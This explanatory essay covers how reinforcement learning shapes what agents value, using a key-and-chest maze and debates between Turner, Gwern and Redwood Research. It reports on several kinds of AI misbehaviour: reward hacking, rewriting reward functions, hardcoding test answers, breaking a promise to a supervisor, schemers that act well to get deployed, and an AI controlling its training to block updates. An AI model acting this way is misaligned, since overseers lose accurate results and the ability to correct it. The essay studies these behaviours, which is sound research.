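# How reinforcement learning can turn means into ends, and whether AI would come to value play

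## What do reward, value and terminal value mean for a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, and a program scores the result with a number called the reward. A training procedure then uses the reward to adjust the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Reinforcement learning grew out of the psychology of animal learning and the engineering of control systems. In the 1990s researchers used it to build a backgammon program that eventually outplayed the best human players, and AI companies now use it to train language models.

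The reward determines which behaviour training strengthens, but it may not determine what the trained agent pursues. The agent might pursue the reward itself, what the designers meant the reward to track, or something that was only useful as a means to one of these. The difference is easy to miss because people use "reward", "goal" and "value" more or less interchangeably.

### The training loop

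In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built a small video game, based on an idea of Barnett's, in which a mouse moves through a maze containing keys and locked chests. The mouse picks up a key by walking onto it. Walking onto a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up one key. In the version that *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes, each opened chest earns a reward of 1, and a key earns nothing. Keys matter only because they open chests, so keys beyond the number of chests are useless.

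Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard loop. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The action changes the environment, and a component Barto calls the critic returns a score. The rule that links situations to actions is the policy. In current systems, the policy is a neural network, whose many adjustable numbers (the parameters) determine how it turns an observation into a probability for each possible action. After a batch of attempts, the training procedure changes the parameters slightly, and the next batch uses the updated policy.

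Barto prefers to call the number in the loop a "reward signal", because it is closer to the output of a brain's reward system than to what psychologists call a "reward". They use that word for objects and events that bring an animal back for more, such as food. In the maze, the opened chest is the reward in this sense, and the 1 is the reward signal. Machine-learning papers usually call the number just "reward".

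A common family of training methods, policy gradients, adjusts the parameters by a rule that fits on one line:

change in parameters = learning rate × (return − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

or, in symbols,

Δθ = α × (G − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would most increase the probability of that action in that situation. Taking the logarithm divides the gradient by the action's current probability, so a rarely chosen action gets a larger update when it works out. Without that correction, the policy could come to favor common actions simply because they are adjusted more often.

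The return G is the total reward that arrives after the action. The baseline b is usually an estimate of the return to expect from that situation, so the bracket measures how much better or worse things went than expected. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates much less noisy. It doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all the actions add up to one, which makes the baseline's contributions cancel. The learning rate α sets the size of the step.

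Suppose the mouse comes to a fork with a key down the left passage, and its policy gives each direction a probability of 50%. It goes left, takes the key and later opens one chest, for a return of 1. If the baseline is 0.4, the return minus the baseline is 0.6, so turning left becomes more likely. If the mouse had opened no chests, the difference would have been −0.4 and turning left would have become less likely. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a single parameter governing the choice, the update after this one success raises the probability of turning left from 50% to about 50.75%. Training consists of an enormous number of small updates like this.

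The rule made the turn towards the key more likely because of a reward that arrived only at the chest. It works on actions and their probabilities, and it has no term for the agent's reason for acting. In the sample code in OpenAI's *Part 3*, a teaching text on policy optimization, the policy network receives only the observation. The code stores the reward in a separate list and uses it only to weight the update.

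Agents also differ in how they choose actions. A model-free agent acts from a stored policy or stored value estimates, and it needs new experience to change them. A model-based agent learns a model of what its actions lead to and plans by comparing predicted outcomes before it acts.

### Three things that go by the name of value

People sometimes call the reward itself the agent's value. In the maze, this would be the 1 the agent gets when a chest opens. The scoring program sets this reward, and it would be the same for any agent, trained or not.

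The value function estimates the future reward that will follow from a situation if the agent keeps behaving as it does now. A mouse holding a key next to a chest has received no reward yet, but the estimate for its situation should be high, and higher than if it had no key. These estimates are predictions and can be wrong. Many training methods learn the value function with a second network and use it as the baseline. This network is also called the critic, which is confusing because Barto uses "critic" for the source of reward outside the agent and "adaptive critic" for the learned predictor inside it. In his account, a rise in the adaptive critic's prediction itself acts as a reward, so the agent can learn before it reaches the final goal.

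Value in the everyday sense is what the agent cares about. For a machine, this need not imply any feeling. It means whatever the agent still pursues when circumstances change and its old way of getting it no longer works. The training code doesn't store this anywhere, so we have to infer it.

An agent's reward, value function and policy can each point toward something different. Langosco and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the reward is for reaching a coin. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, against a wall. The learned value function gave its highest estimates at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The agent kept going right, through the wall, all 114 times it got that far, although following its value estimates would have meant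 stopping at the wall or going back to it.

Some definitions ignore the gap. The Alignment Forum, a forum for AI safety researchers, has a wiki page called *Terminal Value*. For generally intelligent machines with a reward or utility function, the page equates terminal value with getting the highest possible score on that function. This is a fair description of a machine programmed to calculate a utility and act on the result. For a network trained by the loop above, it is a claim about what training produces, and it looks false in the small case of CoinRun.

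### Telling an end from a means

Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* opens with someone who wants chocolate. They have to drive to the supermarket to get it, so they put their car keys in their pocket. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, so they take the keys back out.

An agent values a thing instrumentally if it pursues it because it leads to something else, and terminally if it still pursues it when it knows that nothing further will follow. To tell which, we can remove the payoff, make sure the agent knows it is gone, and see whether the pursuit continues. In the maze, we would weld the chests shut, make sure the mouse knew, and see whether it still went after the keys.

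An agent can value something terminally, as an end in itself, and still give it up for an end it values more. In the essay's example, someone wants to save a sister's life as an end in itself, but would let her die if saving her meant that a black hole swallowed the Earth.

For an ideal planner, the distinction between terminal and instrumental value is exact, as the essay shows with a toy calculation. The planner assigns utility only to outcomes, which is 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies. It believes she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without, so giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 against 0.3, and the planner gives it. Penicillin is valuable only because the planner believes it makes her more likely to live, and a planner who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop giving it at once. On this picture, instrumental value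 is a convenient shortcut that the planner can discard and recompute whenever the facts change.

The test can also be reversed by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the agent still acts. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention this way. Roughly, an agent acts in order to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome from some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. Alice waters her plants so that they grow; if they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't water them. Similarly, in a maze where the chests open by themselves, a mouse that wanted keys only to open chests would walk past the keys.

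This definition deliberately covers means as well as ends. In another of their examples, a robot that has to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. To find out which of these is an end, one has to work along the chain, guaranteeing or removing the later steps and checking whether the robot still intends the earlier ones.

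Mixed motives complicate this. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, but who wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. A mouse could likewise want keys mainly for the chests and a little for themselves. If the chests were removed, it might stop going after keys because its remaining desire for them was too weak to justify the walk. So something an agent stops pursuing once the payoff is gone may still have had some terminal value for it. A careful tester would put a key one step away before concluding that the mouse places no terminal value on keys.

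### Why the test is hard to run on a network

If the trained mouse keeps collecting keys after the chests are shut for good, it may have come to value keys. It may also be acting out of habit, or mistakenly believe the chests can still be opened. Its behavior alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

If the mouse is model-free, its policy may amount to a strong habit of walking towards any key in view. News about chests would not change this habit, which would fade only after many unrewarded trips with training still switched on. Whether the habit counts as valuing keys depends partly on the definition. The wiki entry *terminal vs instrumental* calls a preference terminal if the agent derives it "locally", without looking at further consequences. Read literally, that would make any reflex a terminal value, since a reflex involves no consideration of consequences. Requiring that the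 agent know the payoff is gone excludes reflexes, but it also makes the test inapplicable to an agent that cannot take in the news.

Langosco and colleagues offer a way to separate habit from pursuit. They ask whether a path through an environment is more likely to come from something pursuing a goal or from a fixed device running through its moves. In a small grid world, their method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that reliably walked to where the goal used to be. It assigned about 0.07 to a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random everywhere else. The method needs a prior over possible goals, and they concede that a useful one is hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. The method also doesn't distinguish means from ends, since a mouse that pursues keys as a means is just as goal-directed as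 one that pursues them as an end.

Mistaken belief is even harder to rule out. Every maze in training had chests that opened, so a mouse with a model of its world has good reason to expect more chests that open. Ward and colleagues stress that intentions depend on beliefs. They show that a purely behavioural version of their definition agrees with the belief-based one only if the agent is robustly optimal and adapts its behaviour only to gain utility, which nobody can assume of a trained network. There is also no obvious way to tell the mouse that the chests are now sealed, because it sees only pixels. One could train it on mazes where a red border means that the chests are sealed, but those unrewarded mazes would weaken the key-collecting, which is the behaviour being tested. A language model can read that the payoff is gone, but someone would have to check whether reading this changes what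 it predicts.

Behaviour during ordinary training does not help much either in telling means from ends. Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, points out that people mistake a means for an end when the two reliably go together, and recommends thought experiments that separate them. To find out whether someone values biodiversity for itself, one can ask about a rare rodent species that affects nothing else. The same kind of test works in mazes. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rewarding only chests and rewarding both keys and chests lead to much the same behaviour in most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the behaviours mostly diverge, because an agent that wants keys will make long detours for ones it can never use. Such a maze is a distinguishing situation, one in which pursuing the means and pursuing the end require different actions.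 Langosco and colleagues trained their agent where chests were plentiful, tested it where keys were, and saw it go out of its way to collect surplus keys. Psychologists run a version of this test on rats by making a food sickening and then watching whether the animals still press the lever that used to deliver it.

Reinforcement strengthens whatever the agent did before the reward came, both walking to the key and opening the chest. That leaves open which of these, if any, the agent comes to value for its own sake, and whether it could come to value play or taste in the same way. Barto counts play as intrinsically motivated, meaning that people and animals do it because it is interesting or enjoyable, without any outside reward, but an agent trained only to open chests has no evident use for it.

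## Does an agent trained on reward come to want reward?

The mouse in the maze might want keys, open chests, or the 1 that the scoring program returns when a chest opens. Many researchers have assumed that a capable enough learner would end up wanting the reward itself and would try to seize control of whatever produces it, a behavior called wireheading. On this view, a cleaning robot that someone rewards by pressing a button will eventually try to seize the button.

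In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that nothing in how reinforcement learning works gives reason to expect a trained agent to want reward. Turner, an AI safety researcher who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, says he once held the view he criticizes. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, a mouse that optimized reward would leave a chest that opened but gave no reward, and go to stand on a tile that gave a reward of 1 without opening a chest.

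Turner claims that training won't make reward an agent's main motive. He did expect capable agents to have some weaker desire for reward alongside their other values, and he thinks some people have one. In 2023 he added a note explaining that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, whose update rule appears in the first section.

### What the update strengthens

Suppose you go out for pizza with friends. Before the first bite, you think that the shop is nearby, that it will be fun to see everyone, and that you should put the slice in front of you into your mouth. The taste triggers reward in your brain, and learning then makes the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward more likely next time.

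None of those thoughts has to be about reward. If someone had been thinking "this pizza will activate my reward circuitry", the reward would strengthen that thought too, and after enough repetitions they might come to act for the sake of reward. Turner accepts this as a route to wireheading, but argues that the reward doesn't create the thought in the first place.

He makes the same point with a robot that learns to put trash in a can because a human presses a button each time it does. To avoid the associations of the word "reward", he calls the button a "cognition-updater". Suppose the robot discovers what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but the robot has no reason to want that. It has made all its decisions so far because of trash, and training has strengthened those decisions.

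In November 2022, Turner withdrew his initial claim that policy gradients always strengthen the computations that came before the reward. He wrote instead that they make certain actions more likely in certain situations. The update can also change parameters that played little part in choosing the rewarded action, so it is only approximately true that reward strengthens the computations that preceded it.

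A more serious problem is that some agents already think about reward before reinforcement learning starts. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict a huge amount of text, some of it about reward, graders and AIs that cheat. If it sometimes reasons about what the grader will check, and those attempts score better, reinforcement learning will strengthen that tendency. This follows from Turner's own mechanism, though he said in 2022 that he hadn't yet tried to analyse what pretraining would change.

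Gwern Branwen, a writer on machine learning, accepts the update rule but denies that we can infer from it what the trained network does. A model-free procedure can produce a network that does its own learning and planning, and that inner process may well pursue reward. He contrasts this with a simple network that receives no input and is trained on a slot machine whose left arm pays 1 and right arm pays 0. The network learns to pull the left arm. If training stops and the arms are swapped, it keeps pulling left forever. Even if training resumes, it unlearns the habit slowly.

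The same training rule can also produce a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next and receives the history of its rewards as input. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong arm perhaps five times and then abruptly changes to the other, even though its parameters are frozen. In effect, it has learned how likely a swap is, and five failures are enough evidence that one has happened.

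This shows that we can't tell from the rule whether a trained network will track reward. But the recurrent network can track reward only because reward is one of its inputs, and the policy in OpenAI's sample code doesn't take reward as an input. We also can't tell from the example whether the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because a slot machine has no task apart from the payout.

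Gwern and Turner have a similar dispute about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which searches through possible moves and uses a network to judge the positions it reaches. Gwern regards the network as a cache whose errors disappear with enough search, leaving a program that optimizes only the reward. As evidence, he points out that Go programs of this type give up territory when they are ahead to make the win safer, because they are rewarded for winning and not for the margin. Turner agrees that a system optimizes reward if its search runs directly on reward, but he replies that most of AlphaZero's search uses the network's learned estimates, which may track things that went along with reward in the past. Giving up territory fits either account, since a program that cared about winning rather than reward would do it too.

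### What goes along with reward

Selecting for something doesn't in general produce a mind that aims at it. Training that selects agents for high reward therefore won't necessarily produce agents that want high reward, though many people find it natural to think it will. Turner points out that evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the spread of their genes, but humans mostly don't pursue that.

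He also denies that training selects only for reward. Suppose an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, because agents that want any of the three will score the same. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so an agent that wanted the coin would score the same as one that wanted to go right. Training produced an agent that went right.

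Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argued the opposite at an alignment workshop. According to Turner, Bengio said that trained policies will by default maximize reward even outside the situations they trained in, and he cited work by Michael Cohen, who argues that advanced agents will intervene in the process that provides their reward. Someone who read Turner's account suggested that the two were discussing different things, with Bengio describing what the training procedure searches for and Turner describing what the trained policy does. Turner thought Bengio had meant the policies, but he also reported that Bengio later seemed to back down.

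The claim is strongest for an agent built to predict its reward and plan how to get it. Turner agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent that does this with unlimited computing power, would take over its reward channel, but he doesn't think networks trained in practice become more like AIXI as they improve.

A better objection to the red-object argument is that it works best when training is narrow. If the goal is red in one room and blue in the next, wanting red objects no longer reliably leads to reward. If training includes both mazes and sonnets, wanting to get out of mazes doesn't help with the sonnets. As the tasks become more varied, fewer things correlate with reward in all of them, but the grader's approval always does. Turner wrote in 2022 that a broad curriculum might strengthen reward-focused thinking on every task, while strengthening each task-specific motive only in its own setting.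 He answered that the same training selects equally strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

### Exploration, and agents that would refuse

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm ends up with the policy that earns the most reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates each entry using the values of neighbouring states. If one remote state has an enormous reward, its value spreads back through the table until it reaches the agent's current state. Turner gives the example of cocaine on the other side of the world. If these theorems applied to you, you would eventually travel there and take it, whatever you think of the idea now.

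The convergence theorems for reinforcement learning don't apply to real agents, because they assume that the algorithm covers every state and action, and a real agent that tried everything once would soon destroy itself. An agent that never presses its reward button is never updated toward pressing it. It might press the button by accident early in training, and Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do. This is sensible advice for designers, but it gives no reason to think that the accident won't happen. It is also hard to follow with a language model that writes code in a sandbox, because the model may be able to open the grading script.

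Turner's last premise is that an agent with other values would avoid becoming a reward optimizer. Suppose the robot cares about trash being put away. It foresees that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that cares about the button, and that the trash would then stay where it is, so it doesn't press it. Turner thinks the same reasoning applies to most goals, and that this is why people who care about their dogs don't usually wirehead.

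The reasoning assumes that the other values came first, which pretraining puts in doubt. During training, it can also support the opposite conclusion. A robot that wants to keep caring about trash has a reason to score well, because a low score brings an update that may change what it cares about. So wanting to protect a value could make an agent seek the grader's approval. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that an AI might want to control the button to block updates it wouldn't endorse. He called this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

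One of Turner's footnotes gives some evidence against his view. If people had to choose between pizza without the pleasure and the pleasure without pizza, he thinks most would take the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. Pleasure may not be the same thing as the brain's reward signal, and Turner says he doesn't know how they are related. But the example suggests that pleasure matters to people as more than a by-product.

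### What Turner changed in 2025

By 2025, language models were cheating on programming tasks often enough that people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. Gwern thought so, and cited Claude's "reward hacking" as proof that language models optimize reward. In December 2025, Turner answered that "reward hacking" refers to two different things, which researchers had already conflated in 2016.

In reward optimization, an AI tries to raise its reward number for its own sake, for instance by overwriting its reward function to return the largest possible value. In specification gaming, an AI scores well through an unintended solution, such as hardcoding the answers to a test. Turner thinks nearly everything people have observed is specification gaming, which he made no claim about in his 2022 essay.

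The distinction is useful, but some cases are hard to classify. One reader raised the case of an AI that had to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. This is tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, but it is closer to covering a camera's lens if the timer is an instrument that the reward function reads.

Turner fully stands by two of his claims, that it isn't true by definition that an RL-trained agent wants reward and that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals. He also still expects that reinforcement learning won't produce systems whose main aim is the reward signal. But he withdrew an argument about timing. He had reasoned that a desire for reward would have to form early to become the main motive, and that the agent would have no concept of reward early in training, but language models do have one.

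He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. A model may have learned from its training text both the concept of reward and the stereotype that smart AIs always pursue it, and may act out that stereotype once it believes it is a smart AI. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model put reward first, perhaps just by telling it to.

Turner supports his remaining claim with an experiment that Anthropic published in 2024. The company put Claude through a series of settings where it could cheat in increasingly serious ways. In the last one, it could rewrite its own reward function, and Turner says it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. That result is two years old and concerns only tampering. An agent could also choose ordinary actions because they maximize reward, and Turner said that nobody knew how to test reliably for this.

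He said what would prove him wrong. He predicts that nobody will publish a credible demonstration of an RL-trained system that meets three conditions. It must choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied settings. The preference must come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that teach it. And the system must try to influence the reward signal itself. His second prediction fails only if someone also shows that the behaviour doesn't come from stereotypes about AI, for instance by finding it in a model trained on no text about AI.

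### Motives that score alike

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have a more general account of which motives training produces, called the behavioral selection model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* restates it in a form that dates from January 2026. The model treats each possible motive as a candidate for influence over the deployed AI. A motive produces actions, the actions earn reward, and the reward determines whether training keeps the motive. A motive that survives training then shapes what the AI does in use.

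Three families of motives do about as well as possible in this contest. Fitness-seekers want reward, deployment, or something else closely tied to being selected. Schemers want something they could bring about only after being selected, so they pursue selection as a means. Kludges combine more local motives that together happen to produce the best-scoring behaviour.

Three mice could open chests in the maze for different reasons. One wants the reward of 1. Another wants to get out of the laboratory and opens chests so that the researchers will keep it. A third wants a key whenever it has none and a chest whenever it holds a key. If all three play equally well, they earn the same reward. A researcher who looks only at the scores then can't tell them apart, and the update rule can't select between them, even with more training in the same mazes.

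Which family emerges then depends on other things, such as how simple a motive is and how widely it applies. A single goal that works everywhere has an advantage because every task strengthens it. This favours both fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges.

The argument allows for fitness-seekers that want different things. An agent might care about the reward for the whole episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward, or about the return on its current action, which is the quantity G in the update rule. When a single reward arrives at the end, as is usual for language models, both goals lead to the same behavior. An agent might also want to be the system that the company deploys, and give up reward when doing so would help it get deployed. Redwood Research considers this kind of agent harder to detect, because it would behave well in any test whose result might get it replaced.

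### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

A toy model from March 2026 makes the argument about variety more precise. It sorts an agent's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. The expected reward is then

expected reward = p × r + (1 − p) × l

where p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, r is the average reward on such attempts (the reward-seeking skill), and l is the average reward on the others (the local skill). In the maze, local skill would be knowing how to handle keys and chests. "Reward-seeking" here covers agents that want reward for itself and agents that want it for some further purpose.

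Training pushes all three numbers in whatever direction raises the expected reward. The model writes each of them in terms of its log-odds, and gradient ascent then gives

growth of p ∝ p × (1 − p) × (r − l)

growth of l ∝ (1 − p) × l × (1 − l)

with growth measured in log-odds. So reward-seeking spreads only while it pays better than the alternative, and it spreads slowly while it is rare. Suppose that p is 0.01, r is 0.6 and l is 0.3. The first expression comes to about 0.003 and the second to about 0.21, so the local skill improves about 70 times as fast. It will probably catch up with the reward-seeking skill before reward-seeking has become common, and after that reward-seeking has no advantage left.

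Suppose there are 100 environments, and that a habit of thinking about reward carries over fully from each to all the others, while local skills don't carry over at all. Then p grows 100 times as fast, at about 0.30, while each local skill still improves at 0.21. Reward-seeking now has a good chance of winning out over the local skills. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments are needed for this to happen. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments of varying difficulty gave qualitatively the same result.

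This result depends on the assumptions that reward-seeking gives better results on average at the start and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as the alternatives. The second assumption may well be false for the skills that matter most, since arithmetic and careful reading carry over to many tasks and have nothing to do with reward. The model also treats each attempt as either reward-seeking or not, adds up the transfer between environments linearly, and makes the two skills independent, although an agent that can tell what the grader rewards must still know how to produce it. Nobody has yet measured the initial advantage or the transfer in a real training run. The model shows that Turner's worry about broad curricula can come true, and roughly what to measure to find out whether it does.

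### Tests on language models

In March 2026 OpenAI reported on how o3, a reasoning model, changed during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. As training went on, it wrote more about how the task might be graded or monitored, which the researchers call metagaming. It also searched more often for an assumed grader.

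In a task where the model could falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer thinking doesn't explain the rise. Safety training later cut the rate of metagaming on that task from 54.9% to 2.7%, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible coding task. OpenAI can't yet say whether the large drop means the model stopped thinking about grading or stopped writing it down.

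A sentence about reward in a chain of thought is weak evidence that the model wants reward. As Turner points out, "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be a loose way of talking about doing well, an imitation of how AIs talk in the training text, a step towards some other goal, or a real desire for reward. A better test is to change what the model believes about the reward and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

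*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users'. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned, for example, that OpenAI's grader rewards a compact style of Python loop while users prefer the longer form, and the other learned the reverse. If the two copies write code differently, the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

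The documents have to say that the grader and users have different tastes. When the documents described only the grader's taste, models inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that wanted to please users would also have changed its style. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one each to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership. They could mostly tell with it which was which, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four evaluations.

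They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 from the same capabilities training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law as training went on. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on some evaluations and doubtful on others.

In a higher-stakes version, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't complete its coding task without it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

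The 9% result comes close to meeting Turner's definition. In that condition, the late checkpoint usually left the task undone because it believed the grader rewarded this, even though it had also learned that the company's leadership wanted the task finished. Turner had said in 2025 that there was no reliable test for reward optimization without tampering, and this is a fair attempt at one. It doesn't settle his prediction, because the model didn't try to alter the reward signal. The checkpoints also had no safety training, and the results cover only a small range of tasks.

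Specification gaming and reward-seeking may be less separate in practice than in theory. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that others had trained to cheat on tests. On the choice of loop style, its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, against 33 for the unmodified model, which suggests that it had learned more than a few tricks. In the same comparison with another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose much less, from 2 points to 15. Some cheating is also aimed at the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

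None of these tests can show whether a model wants the grader's approval as an end or as a means, and Højmark and colleagues acknowledge this about their own. An agent protecting some other goal will follow the grader just as closely as one that cares only about the grader's approval. Redwood Research suggests an "honest test", which is to give the AI real control over its own training inside a sealed environment, truthfully tell it so, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An agent that wants reward on the current episode should do this, but a schemer protecting another goal should not, because that would expose it.

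The AI would have to believe the offer, though, and current models are suspicious. When Højmark and colleagues openly stated a conflict between the grader and the user in the prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with the user because the graders would reward that.

The answer might also change during training. A schemer needs extra reasoning to link approval to its real goal, but this reasoning never changes what it does in training. Redwood Research thinks the reasoning may therefore gradually disappear, leaving an agent that seeks approval with no further purpose.

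## How can reinforcement turn a means into an end?

A schemer that kept seeking approval after losing its reason for doing so would have turned a means into an end. The mouse might do the same with keys, taking them at first because they open chests and still wanting them when there are no chests left to open.

Reinforcement could turn a means into an end in several ways. A reward strengthens every decision that came before it, including the decision to take the key. An agent that learns to predict reward comes to treat getting a key as a sign that reward is coming. Training may never include a maze in which wanting keys and wanting open chests lead to different behaviour. The designers may also reward keys by mistake. The agent can be left with a habit, a mistaken prediction or something closer to a real goal, and further training removes some of these much more easily than others.

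### One reward, shared among many decisions

The credit assignment problem is the difficulty of working out which actions led to a reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt, 2023) describes it as learning from limited experience how much an action influenced an outcome. When a single reward arrives at the end, the policy gradient rule handles this crudely, by crediting every earlier action with the whole reward.

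Suppose the mouse makes two decisions in each attempt, whether to take the key and whether to try the chest. Each has a probability of 50%, and the chest opens only if the mouse does both. The mouse therefore succeeds a quarter of the time, and the baseline is 0.25. The changes are easiest to follow in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of doing something divided by the probability of not doing it. When the mouse succeeds, the return minus the baseline is 0.75. The gradient of the log-probability is one minus the current probability, which is 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, the log-odds of each decision rise by

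0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375

and each probability goes from 50% to about 59%.

Taking the key and opening the chest both get an update of 0.375, and nothing in the update marks the key as only a means. If the mouse spins around on the way, as it does half the time, spinning gets the same update.

Language models often learn from updates like this. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the average reward of those attempts is the baseline. In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) show that if the only reward comes at the end, every word or word fragment in an attempt gets the same credit, whether it is decisive or filler. *TACO* (2026), a paper on models that use tools, points out that this equal credit strengthens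 a tool call whenever the final answer is right, even if the call contributed nothing. It also weakens a correct call whenever a later one makes the answer wrong.

Over many attempts, however, spinning and taking the key fare differently. Spinning turns up in failures as often as in successes, so its increases and decreases tend to cancel. The average change in log-odds has the same form as in the toy model of reward-seeking. For a decision with probability p, it is

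learning rate × p × (1 − p) × (average return with the action − average return without it)

For spinning, the difference in returns is zero. For taking the key, it is 0.5 at the start, because the mouse goes on to open the chest half the time, and the average change is 0.125. So with enough attempts the rule separates actions that help from those that don't, and taking the key does help. Finer credit assignment doesn't change this. *DRACO* (2026), for example, replaces GRPO's uniform credit with a separate amount for each step. A method like that could stop the mouse from learning to spin after one lucky success, but it would still correctly strengthen key-taking.

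This gives the mouse a habit. It becomes more likely to take a key in situations like those in training, whatever made it take the key before. If it took the key as part of a plan to open the chest, the update may strengthen the plan, but it may also strengthen a direct link between seeing a key and walking to it. Mishra and colleagues suggest that uniform credit strengthens successful sequences as whole units, which may be why models trained with GRPO repeat successful patterns of reasoning but struggle to recombine them. They didn't test this explanation. Their experiment measured gradients in a small model doing school mathematics, not the model's ability to recombine patterns.

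Sealing the chests and leaving training on wouldn't remove the habit by itself. If no attempt earns anything, the average return is zero with or without the key, so the average change is zero too. In GRPO this holds for each group of attempts, not only on average. Mishra and colleagues prove that when all the attempts at a problem get the same reward, that problem contributes nothing to the update. Updates from other tasks might still disturb the habit, because they change the same parameters.

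For the habit to fade reliably, taking the key has to reduce the mouse's reward, for example by using up time it could have spent earning reward elsewhere. Even then the habit can fade very slowly, because the mouse rarely leaves a key alone and so rarely finds out that leaving it is better. If the mouse takes the key 99% of the time and each wasted trip reduces its reward by 0.1, the log-odds of taking the key change by an average of 0.99 × 0.01 × (−0.1), or about −0.001, per attempt.

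### When a key becomes good news

An agent that learns a value function can get a learning signal from a key even when no chest opens. Many such agents learn by comparing each prediction with the next one. The quantity they use is the temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γ × V(next situation) − V(current situation)

where r is the reward for the step, V is the estimated value and γ is a discount factor that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9, and a mouse that has just picked up a key must take five steps to reach a chest before it can open it for a reward of 1. Holding the key is then worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

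Suppose the mouse finds a key in a place where its estimate was zero. Taking the key brings no reward, but δ is 0.9 × 0.59, or about 0.53. An agent that uses δ in its policy update will strengthen whatever it did to get the key, just as if it had received a reward of 0.53. It could learn this way to press a lever that dispenses keys, even in attempts that end before it reaches a chest.

The key acquires its value gradually. If all the estimates start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, opening the chest for the first time raises only one estimate, the one for standing at the chest with a key, to 0.1. On the next trip, the estimate for the position one step earlier rises to 0.009. The estimate for picking up the key doesn't rise until the sixth trip.

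The 0.59 is a prediction of reward from chests, so it isn't a terminal value. If someone seals the chests, it becomes a mistaken prediction, and an agent that is still learning can correct it. The fading of a learned behaviour or value once reward stops is called extinction, a term that comes from experiments on animals. Suppose that after each key the agent compares its estimate with what it actually earned, which is now nothing. At a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded key removes a tenth of the estimate, and after ten keys it is

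0.59 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.21

An agent that learns only from one step to the next takes much longer, because the correction starts at the chest and has to move back through the earlier steps. In this example, the estimate for the key barely changes in the first ten failed trips and takes about 65 trips to fall to 0.21.

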